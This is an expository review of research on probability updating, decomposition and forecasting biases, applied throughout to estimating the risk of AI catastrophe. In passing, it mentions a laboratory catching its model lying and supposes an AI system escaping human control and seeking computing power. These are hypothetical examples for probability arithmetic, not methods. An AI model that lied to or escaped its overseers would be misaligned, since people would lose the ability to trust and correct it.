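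A smaller experiment by Lawrence Phillips, which Edwards includes in the same report, provides better evidence because it had a correct answer. Participants' own odds were much less extreme than the correct odds. The odds calculated from their likelihood ratios were roughly right, sometimes a little too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

In this project, Edwards and five colleagues first tried to estimate the probability of each report under each hypothesis separately, but could not. A report that a reception cake had candied flowers on it is more probable under any hypothesis than a report that it had candied edelweiss, because the second report is more specific. The irrelevant detail lowers the report's probability under each hypothesis but cancels out of the ratio, so people found the ratio easier to judge. Someone weighing a safety researcher's resignation from an AI company can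 likewise ignore the probability that it would happen on that particular day.

In a follow-up with 11 of the students, those who saw the running odds while they worked moved only about two thirds as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those who did not. Edwards suspected that the students who saw the odds were partly choosing ratios to produce the total they wanted. A forecaster filling in a spreadsheet that shows the updated probability of catastrophe after each entry could easily do the same.

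### A test with right answers

*The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation* (Schum, Goldstein and Southard, 1965) compared human and computed probabilities in a simulation at Ohio State University where the experimenters knew the truth. Four trained participants watched an imaginary enemy gather its forces and judged which of eight plans each buildup belonged to. Each buildup had 25 attributes, such as the number of tank battalions or the distance between supply units. Over 30 four-hour sessions, the participants judged 180 buildups, one of which the researchers later discarded. At the start of each session, they learned the correct answers from the previous one.

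For each buildup, the participants gave a probability for each plan. They also estimated how often each attribute went with each plan, and a computer combined those estimates using a version of Bayes' theorem that allows for uncertain observations. The computed probabilities ranked the correct plan first 387 times out of 716 (54%), compared with 339 times (47%) for the participants' direct answers. Three of the four participants did worse than the calculation based on their own estimates, and one did better.

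The computer's advantage was largest at the beginning. It gave the correct plan a higher average probability than the participants did until about the fifteenth session, when the participants caught up. The overall difference was not statistically significant. Schum and colleagues found from questionnaires that people coped with the volume of data by ignoring much of it. Even after 28 sessions, two participants were discarding at least 8 of the 25 attributes, while one of the best participants used as many as 23.

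That second measure also made the participants look more accurate than they were, because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose someone thinks one plan is 60% likely and another 40%. If they report those probabilities, they can expect to put an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, on the correct plan. If they report 100% for the likelier plan, they can expect an average of 0.60. The Brier score removes this incentive, but the experimenters did not use it, and participants' answers did drift toward 100%.

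In a second experiment, the relationships between attributes and plans changed every ten sessions and the quality of the reports declined. The people named the correct plan 406 times out of 720 and the computer 400 times. With the poorest reports, the computer was correct 136 times and the people 121 times, but the difference was not statistically significant. Together, the two experiments suggest that calculating helps modestly, mainly when people are new to a problem or have more evidence than they can keep in mind.

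Forecasters of AI catastrophe are in that position, but they lack the help these participants had. The participants could estimate each attribute's frequency by keeping tallies, and they received the correct answers throughout. The experimenters had also drawn the attributes separately for each buildup, which made the attributes conditionally independent.

### Why people revise too little

Whether PIP is a good remedy for conservatism depends on what causes it. Psychologists proposed three explanations: people might misjudge each piece of evidence, judge each piece correctly but combine the pieces badly, or be reluctant to give extreme answers. If they misjudge each piece, their ratios will be wrong, and multiplying them by computer will compound the errors. PIP would help in the other two cases, because the computer combines the evidence and people only have to give moderate numbers.

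The first explanation had some support from experiments in which people's final probabilities followed correctly from their mistaken beliefs about how likely various samples were. Edwards objected that each sample contained several items, such as chips, so participants had already combined evidence when they judged it. For the second explanation, *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) reviews studies in which multiplying people's own ratios gave better answers than asking them for final odds. In one, described by Edwards, nurses judged what might be wrong with patients after surgery, and their ratios implied much greater certainty than their stated probabilities did.

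Du Charme nevertheless favored the third explanation. In his experiments, people revised their odds almost perfectly until the odds reached about 10 to 1 in either direction, and then revised them too little. When he started people at different prior odds, the accurate range moved to center on the new starting point. If the same is true of AI risk, someone who starts at 1% would update well until they reached about 9%, and would then respond too little to further evidence of danger, however strong it was.

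Eils, Seaver and Edwards (1977), in *Developing the Technology of Probabilistic Inference*, tried to spare people from having to multiply or give extreme answers. They drew sticks, each part yellow and part blue, from one of two populations, and asked 20 students which population the sticks came from. Half the students stated their total certainty after each stick. The others stated the average certainty per stick, and the researchers multiplied this average, expressed as a logarithm, by the number of sticks. On a scale where 1 means people respond to the evidence exactly as much as they should, the students who gave totals scored 0.28 and those who gave averages scored 1.26.

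A larger experiment with 90 students added a group who judged the likelihood ratio of each stick separately. They scored 1.36, almost the same as the averaging group, while the students who gave totals scored 0.37. For evidence worth 100 to 1, someone scoring 0.37 would say about 5 to 1, while multiplying the ratios given by someone scoring 1.36 would produce about 500 to 1. Both answers are far off. The calculated one is closer on a logarithmic scale, but it overstates the strength of the evidence.

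Eils and colleagues cite later work in which Gloria Wheeler and Edwards found little sign of people misjudging single items and refuted some of Du Charme's findings. Wheeler and Edwards still thought that all three causes probably contributed.

Almost all these experiments used conditionally independent evidence. Edwards deliberately chose unrelated reports for the PIP test and said that researchers should repeat it with scenarios in which one event leads to another. He expected PIP to do better again, though perhaps by a smaller margin. AI news is more like those scenarios, because one discovery can set off several other events.

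Dependence between pieces of evidence can also make them stronger together than separately. Edwards gives the example of a murder in which the blow came from behind and to the left, and the suspect is left-handed. Suppose that 10% of people are left-handed, and that 90% of left-handed killers and 10% of right-handed ones would strike from the left. Taken separately, the suspect's handedness and the direction of the blow each have a likelihood ratio of 1. But if the suspect is guilty, the probability of finding both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If a random stranger did it, 18% of killers would strike from the left and 10% of suspects would be left-handed, so the probability of both is 1.8%. The two facts together therefore have a likelihood ratio of 5, but a forecaster who judged them one at a time would treat them as no evidence of guilt.

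To test whether people treat pieces of evidence as independent, Fox and Hackett (1964) showed them the same items in forward and reverse order, according to Edwards's report. People gave an item different weights depending on its position, and the experimenters concluded that they were not judging the items independently. However, the experiment compared one precise hypothesis with a vague alternative that, like "no AI catastrophe", covered many possibilities. With such an alternative, early items change the correct likelihood ratio for later ones, so the participants' answers were consistent with Bayes' theorem.

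### Weak clues and strong ones

Edwards's exception for nearly worthless evidence turned out to be important. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out that the chip experiments had mostly used strong evidence. In the many studies where participants saw a single draw, the chance of drawing the majority color was always at least 60%, so the likelihood ratio was at least 1.5. Augenblick and his colleagues ran the task on 500 people, using two decks of cards and a much wider range of ratios. Participants underreacted to strong evidence, as in earlier studies, but overreacted when the ratio was below 1.5. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was.

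The proposed explanation is that people usually know which conclusion a piece of evidence supports but are unsure how strong it is, so they assume a moderate strength and overestimate weak evidence and underestimate decisive evidence. The effect was larger among people who had less experience with the task and among those who said they were less certain of their answers. It remained when the two decks were not equally likely at the start.

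Similar patterns appeared outside the card task. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket has little effect on who wins, and underreacted to those in the fourth. Prices in sports betting markets and in options on the S&P 500 also moved too much when the result was far off, but this excess disappeared or reversed as the result approached.

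A coherent forecaster's expected future belief equals the present one, and the researchers used this rule to judge market prices without knowing the correct probabilities. They measured movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. It follows from the rule that a coherent forecaster's movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 20% and back has a movement of 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.02, but is exactly as uncertain as before. Anyone can do that once for good reasons, but if many forecasts swing back and forth like this, the forecasters are overreacting.

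This test doesn't require the event to have happened, so researchers could apply it to published estimates of AI catastrophe. They would need many series of estimates, and forecasters who all follow the same news would provide less information than the same number of independent forecasters.

Most evidence about AI catastrophe consists of weak clues, such as a test result or a change in a company's policy. Suppose a forecaster who starts at 5% sees 20 independent clues, each with a true likelihood ratio of 1.1. Their combined ratio is about 6.7, which should raise the estimate to 26%. If the forecaster treats each clue as if it were two, the combined ratio is about 45 and the estimate becomes 70%. The chip experiments suggest that forecasters who looked at all 20 clues together, as one fairly strong body of evidence, would raise their estimate too little.

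The same bias may explain part of PIP's result. The reports in Edwards's scenarios were mostly weak, and people using PIP had to consider each one separately, so some of the extra certainty PIP produced may have been unjustified. But Edwards warned the PIP group that a ratio as large as 2 would be rare, which probably restrained their estimates.

Tempering would not fully correct this pattern, because it shrinks all the ratios, including the strong ones that people already understate. A better correction would depend on the strength of the evidence.

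It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people notice the evidence, know which way it points, can roughly estimate its strength and realize that their estimate is imprecise. In AI safety, people often disagree about which way the evidence points. When a laboratory catches its model lying, one person may take this as proof that models are dangerous and another as proof that the tests work.

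### Formulas with and without a track record

A much larger body of research compares expert judgment with formulas on real cases. Psychologists call the two methods clinical and mechanical prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert studies a person's file, sometimes discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In mechanical prediction, an equation or other fixed procedure turns the same information into an answer. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 comparisons and found that the mechanical method was almost always as good as or better than the clinical one.

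*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies of health and behavior, found that mechanical predictions, which use a formula, were about 10% more accurate on average than human judgment. They were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

Explicit updating on AI risk is not necessarily more accurate than holistic judgment. Many of the formulas that beat experts got their weights from past cases. To predict which prisoners will reoffend, for example, a statistician can take the records of several thousand released prisoners and choose the weights for age and previous convictions that best fit who reoffended. A formula made this way beats experts partly because its weights are based on more cases than any expert can remember. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so a person has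 to guess the weights.

Formulas also have the advantage of consistency, which does not depend on past outcomes. They use every item each time and give the same answer to the same evidence. The Ohio State experiment allows a rough separation of the two advantages because it included a third method, in which the computer learned the frequencies from the outcomes without using the participants' estimates. That method put the correct plan first in 96 of 179 cases, or 54%, the same rate as the calculation based on people's estimates. Consistent combination therefore seems to have provided all the improvement in that setting. But the participants had formed their estimates by counting outcomes, so the result is weak evidence about ratios that people have to invent.

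Intelligence agencies have tried to structure their analysis without using numbers. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, the analyst draws up a table with hypotheses along the top and pieces of evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis, then favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Like a likelihood ratio, the table makes people consider how well the evidence fits the alternatives, but it doesn't specify how far each mark should change a probability.

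Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on a problem with a correct probabilistic answer. Analysts recently trained in the method used it, while others from the same cohort worked however they liked. The trained group was better at recognizing which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent. In a related study of 50 analysts, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that trained analysts did not follow all the steps. They found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, and the method may have made judgments more inconsistent.

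Mandel and his colleagues got much better results by adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. They made each analyst's probabilities add up correctly and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. The analysts had not stated any likelihood ratios, so this result doesn't test explicit updating. It suggests that people who want more accurate estimates of AI risk could start by making each forecaster's numbers consistent and combining several forecasters' estimates, whichever method the forecasters used.

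### The Rootclaim debate

A bet about the origin of COVID-19 is a real-world example. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions. It had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and it offered to bet $100,000 on a debate. Peter Miller took the bet and argued that the virus had spread from animals at the city's Huanan seafood market. Two judges with scientific training heard the arguments over several long sessions, and in early 2024 both decided in Miller's favor.

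Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), compares six analyses that used explicit probabilities, two by the debaters and four by other people. Their final odds spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's figure, which Alexander did not take entirely seriously, they spanned about seven. Without Wilf's as well, the other four still differed by a factor of about 50, enough for one person to put the probability of a market origin at 33% and another at 96%.

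These six people had heard much the same evidence and could all do the arithmetic, but they chose different ratios and disagreed about which facts to count as separate evidence. Stating the ratios let them see where they disagreed, which would have been harder with holistic estimates, but it did not bring their answers together. Six people are too few to show how much analysts would usually differ, and nobody can score their estimates because the origin of the virus remains disputed.

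The judges gave great weight to the location of the earliest known cases, which clustered around a market that sold live wild animals. They thought this would be a remarkable coincidence if the virus had come from a laboratory elsewhere in the city. Rootclaim had relied heavily on the furin cleavage site, an unusual feature of the virus's genome, as a sign of engineering. The judges did not think this evidence outweighed the early cases.

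Rootclaim paid but did not change its conclusion. It replied that the judges had made mistakes in probabilistic reasoning and that a live debate rewards command of detail over careful inference. Its main objection was that a crowded market is a likely place for an outbreak to grow and be noticed even if the virus started somewhere else, so the cluster there was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

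That ratio depends on what the analyst assumes about a laboratory escape. An analyst who treats the market as one of 10,000 places in Wuhan where a first cluster was equally likely to appear will get a ratio in the thousands. The ratio can't be above 10 if the analyst thinks an escaped virus had a one in ten chance of first being noticed there. Records of where other outbreaks were first noticed could help narrow that gap.

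## What happens when a probability is split into parts

The analysts in the Rootclaim debate divided up the evidence, whereas a stage estimate divides up the outcome, on the theory that people can judge several small questions better than one large one. Psychologists have mostly tested this theory on quantities, such as the weight of tobacco a country grows in a year. Tests on probabilities are rarer and have had conflicting results, and none of those described below concerned AI catastrophe.

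### Guessing quantities

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania up to five questions with known answers. About half the students in each class answered directly. The others answered smaller questions whose answers could be multiplied or added to give the total. For one question, students estimated how many postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent to a radio station to win a free concert. Those given the split version estimated the population of the metropolitan area, the percentage of people in high school, the percentage of high school students who took part, and the average number of cards per participant.

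The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the guess and the true figure by the smaller. If the answer is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 are both wrong by a factor of 5. Students who answered the split version did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. Splitting helped most on the hardest questions. Students estimated the number of families in the United States well with either version. The true number of postcards was 66.5 million, and the median direct guess was wrong by a factor of 831 in one group and 351 in another. Splitting the question reduced these factors to 148 and 185.

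MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, report that the original article misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion and that other papers repeated the figure without question. Dividing it by a few hundred thousand high school students would have exposed the error, because each student would have had to write more than 100,000 cards.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helps only when the answer is both uncertain and extreme (in the millions or more). They collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten questions. The table shows the typical factor by which people's answers were wrong.

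| Quantity | Direct guess | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
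| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The first four answers are about 4,000 or less, and splitting made the estimates worse for three of them. The other six are above 3.5 million, and splitting improved the estimates for five of them, sometimes by a lot. The worst result was for the question about Argentine immigrants. People disagreed about each part as much as about the answer itself, so they had to make several hard guesses instead of one, and the errors multiplied.

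MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that, for splitting to help, people need to know the parts better than the whole, and their errors on the parts should not all run in the same direction. Splitting did little to reduce people's overconfidence in their answers. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were, compared with 33% expected and 9% actual for people who split the question.

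This is a problem for the advice in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, which recommends splitting a question only when people can judge the parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the whole. Confidence is easy to ask about, but it was a poor guide to accuracy in these experiments. The same work suggests splitting a question in several ways and combining the results, which would at least show when an answer depends on one particular list of parts.

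These findings give limited support to estimating AI risk in stages. Much of the improvement came from sparing people a direct guess at a number in the millions, which is harder to grasp than a probability of 5% or 20%. A probability of one in several million might be just as hard to grasp. MacGregor and Armstrong say that very small numbers could count as extreme, and mention the one in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism next year, but they did not test any. The parts were also more familiar than the parts of an AI forecast. Most people have some idea of the population of the United States, and the rest can look it up, but no one can look up the probability that an AI system will escape human control once it is powerful enough to do so.

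### Splitting a probability

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. For a direct answer, a student gave the probability that a statement A was true. For a split answer, the student judged how likely A was if a related event occurred and if it did not. The standard way to combine these two judgments is to average them, weighting each by the probability of its case.

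The split answers were more accurate. They were also more reliable, meaning they changed less when students took the questionnaire again. According to the paper, this is because combining the answers reduces random error and makes the results less extreme.

Both effects come from averaging. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% if governments regulate AI strictly and 30% if they do not, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. The overall estimate is the average, 20%. If each conditional estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the average is typically off by only about 7. A stage estimate gets no such benefit, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps along a single path.

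Less extreme answers help in a quiz if people are too sure of what they know, but they don't always help in estimating risk. If the best estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.1%, a procedure that pulls people away from zero will make their estimates worse.

In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) ran a test more like a stage estimate. Their 36 participants forecast real events, including compound events in which more than one thing had to happen. Participants judged some of these compound events as a whole and also gave probabilities for the parts, some conditional on others, which the researchers then combined. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the holistic ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. People also judged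 compound events about as well as simple ones, which weakens the case for splitting them up.

The study has an awkward result for explicit updating too. Of the 36 participants, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. Wright and colleagues advise untrained forecasters to use probabilities. A forecaster who wants to update on evidence can state the prior as a percentage and then convert it to odds. The experiment did not test likelihood ratios, which people may find easier or harder than odds.

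Both studies are small, and they tested different kinds of splitting, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. Averaging over two cases may well improve a forecast even if multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps does not.

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* reports little further support for splitting. It quotes a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had rarely compared split forecasts with those of a control group, and that many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith". Most successes in that survey involved series of figures over time. In one experiment, for example, people did better when they estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. As the review points out, this has little in common with multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events.

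The review proposes an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts between them, spending 20 minutes on each and splitting the question in about half of the cases, chosen at random. This would take each forecaster less than six hours, although so few forecasts could reveal only a large difference. Without the fixed time, any improvement from splitting could be due to extra thought, since, as one reader commented, splitting a question makes people think about it for longer.

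Another reader offered sports betting as a counterexample, since the natural way to estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup is to estimate its chance of winning each match. But bookmakers can check those estimates against thousands of earlier matches, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

People also make systematic errors that depend on how an outcome is described. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power, and asked people to rank several statements about her by probability. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers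 described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got it right. The fuller description makes Linda resemble a feminist, and people had judged how well each statement fitted her instead of how probable it was.

The conjunction fallacy also affects forecasts, including those of professionals. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations that year. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the second outcome is only one way the first could happen.

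The difference was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The forecasters gave the fall a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a fall in consumption makes people think of higher prices anyway, so mentioning them adds less. A story therefore raises an estimate most when it supplies a cause people would not have thought of themselves.

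Since different people answered the two versions of each question, no forecaster contradicted themselves. The comparison shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. The story may have led the second group to estimate too high, or the first group may have estimated too low because it failed to imagine how relations could break down. Neither the invasion nor the suspension happened in 1983, but this gives little reason to prefer one estimate over the other, since both were below half a percent.

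A reader might give AI catastrophe a probability of 3%, then read a detailed account of a laboratory losing control of its models and raise it to 10%. Some increase is reasonable if the account describes a route to catastrophe that the reader had overlooked, but the new estimate is too high if the account only adds details to a route already considered. Detailed stories about AI curing diseases under careful supervision could lower the same reader's estimate.

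In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people did contradict themselves. The researchers asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. The error rate fell to 31% when the researchers first asked what percentage of the men were over 55, and to 25% when they asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages.

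This gives some reason to write out the steps of a forecast, because estimating in stages also makes people put a figure on the first step before they combine it with the next. Writing out the steps doesn't remove the fallacy altogether. A forecaster might calculate a 10% chance of AI catastrophe through one particular series of steps, and on another day give a holistic estimate of 5% for AI catastrophe of any kind. These estimates are inconsistent, because one route can't be more probable than all routes together. Each figure may look reasonable alone, so a forecaster who uses both methods should compare them.

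### Listing more possibilities

Splitting an outcome into kinds, such as accidents and deliberate attacks, raises a different problem. *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) is the support for its alternative, then

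judged probability of A = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

People usually judge a description to have more support when someone "unpacks" it by naming the possibilities within it. Listing the forms an event could take therefore makes it seem more probable, and listing the alternatives makes it seem less probable.

An invented example shows how a questionnaire can change a forecaster's probability without giving them any new information about AI. Suppose a forecaster's support is 1 for "AI catastrophe" and 9 for "no AI catastrophe", which gives a judged probability of catastrophe of 10%. If the questionnaire splits catastrophe into engineered pandemics, loss of control and other disasters, support for catastrophe might rise to 1.5, and its judged probability would rise to 1.5/10.5, or 14%. If the questionnaire instead lists several ways for AI to turn out safe, support for safety might rise to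 12, and the judged probability of catastrophe would fall to 1/13, or 8%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in professionals judging a case in their own field. They gave 59 doctors at Stanford University a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the longer list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one.

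In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each average was also higher than that outcome's frequency in the medical literature. The physicians apparently gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the ones that the question did not spell out.

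The effect probably doesn't arise because people take a question as a hint that the outcome is fairly likely. The Tel Aviv physicians knew that their colleagues were considering other outcomes, so they had less reason to take their own question as a hint. A hint should also have an effect when there are only two possibilities, and Redelmeier and colleagues found none there. When some medical students judged the probability that a patient would survive his stay in hospital and others the probability that he would die, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues have since found cases where the two probabilities add up to more than 100% and cases where they add up to less, so support theory can't fully predict the effect of rewording a question.

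In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports similar behavior among political experts. He had specialists work through detailed scenarios for a country's future, such as Quebec's possible secession from Canada. As they did so, they gave higher probabilities to many of the scenarios, and their totals rose above 100%. The exercise most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their flexibility also helped them see how almost any scenario could happen.

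AI safety researchers think of ways for AI to cause a disaster and describe them in detail, but they do this less for futures without one. Support theory suggests that describing these routes to disaster would raise their estimates of the risk even if the routes were no more probable than they had first thought. People who spend their time planning profitable uses for AI may have the opposite bias. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A forecaster who lists six kinds of AI catastrophe could also list six kinds of future without one, although nobody has shown that this would make the forecast accurate.

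### What people leave off the list

A list can also be too short. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein 2012, first published as an article in 1978) studied diagrams that engineers use to find how a system might fail. Its diagram of why a car might not start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. People imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many of the failures belonged to each branch.

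Some people saw a version without three of the main branches. They should have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "all other problems", but they moved far too few. Even experienced mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and non-mechanics did worse. Dividing one branch into two also made that cause of failure seem more important, as support theory would later predict.

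*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compares experts with laypeople on the same kind of task. The experts were less biased, but they still did not fully allow for the missing branches. Expertise in AI might therefore reduce this bias without removing it.

Suppose a forecaster lists three routes to AI catastrophe and assigns them a total of 12%. The forecaster would assign 8% to the other routes if someone described them, but assigns only 4% to "anything else", so the overall estimate is 16% instead of 20%. The researchers in the experiment knew which branches they had removed, but nobody has a complete diagram of the routes to AI catastrophe, so nobody can measure how much the existing lists leave out.

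Omissions can also make an estimate too high. A forecaster who lists the stages of a catastrophe may forget an obstacle, such as the need for an escaped AI system to obtain computing power without anyone cutting it off. If the forecaster has not allowed for that obstacle in judging the other stages, the product of their probabilities will be too high. Neglecting what is not on the list can therefore bias an estimate in either direction, depending on whether the missing item is a route to catastrophe or an obstacle to one.

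### Chains and alternatives

People also misjudge how probabilities combine, even when they know each one exactly. In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), people chose between pairs of bets. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, a probability of 50%. Most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, although the probability of that is 0.9⁷, or 48%. But they preferred the 50% bet to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

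The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little. They therefore overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will. Tversky and Kahneman point out that this makes plans seem more likely to succeed than they are, because a plan succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways.

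Applied to AI, the same mistake can raise or lower an estimate. First, suppose that a catastrophe requires five stages and that each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17, or 17%

A holistic estimator who thinks that every step is likely, and does not multiply, might give 40%. Now suppose instead that there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 5%. The probability that at least one of them happens is one minus the probability that all five fail to happen:

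1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, or 23%

Someone who considers the routes one by one and finds each unlikely might give 10%. In these examples, holistic judgment makes the first estimate too high and the second too low. Doing the arithmetic corrects both errors if the inputs are right.

Errors in the inputs matter more when every stage must happen than when any one route is enough. Changing each of the five stages from 70% to 80% raises the answer from 17% to 33%, while changing each of the five routes from 5% to 6% raises it only from 23% to 27%. Some critics think people who write out a long series of stages tend to set each probability too low, which they consider part of the multiple-stage fallacy.

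Both calculations also depend on how the parts are related. If the forecaster estimated each 70% without assuming that the earlier stages had happened, the probability of all five stages could be anything from zero to 70%. If the five routes all depend on the same breakthrough, they would tend to happen together, and the total would be less than 23%. If they always happened together, the total would be 5%.

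The two examples can describe the same risk from opposite sides. Avoiding catastrophe in the second example is also a chain, since all five routes must fail, each with a probability of 95%. The probability that they all fail is 77%, but people who think of safety as five very likely successes will tend to estimate it higher. Whether someone overestimates or underestimates the risk may therefore depend on whether they think of disaster or safety as the outcome that needs many steps.

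A forecaster can have several of these biases at once, so nobody can say in advance whether the final estimate will be too high or too low. Suppose a forecaster judges the five-stage catastrophe as a whole and gives it 30%, when multiplying the stages would have given 17%, and also overlooks three other independent routes. If each of those routes has a probability of 5%, the correct total is 29% and the two errors almost cancel. At 1% each, the correct total is 19% and the forecaster's 30% is much too high. At 10% each, the correct total is 39% and the forecaster's estimate is too low.

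## What accurate forecasters do in tournaments

Because these biases can cancel out, people might forecast accurately without following any recommended procedure. In tournaments, researchers ask many people to predict real events, find out who was accurate, and then study how those people worked.

The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won a contest between five university-based teams that ran from 2011 to 2015, sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They gave probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio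 Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister, would leave office before 2012. The 199 questions from those two years stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418.

Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could revise their forecasts at any time. Each forecast counted every day until the forecaster changed it, and the researchers averaged the daily Brier scores on the original 0-to-2 scale.

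### An hour of training

The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a course and others to none, so a difference in accuracy between the groups is good evidence that the course had an effect. In the first year, the project offered two courses, each about 45 minutes long. Probability training told people to look for a reference class, average several estimates of the same thing, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Scenario training told them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The project later merged the two courses and added material on political institutions.

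Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report the results for individual forecasters over all four years.

| Year | Course | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Combined, with politics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Combined, with politics | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

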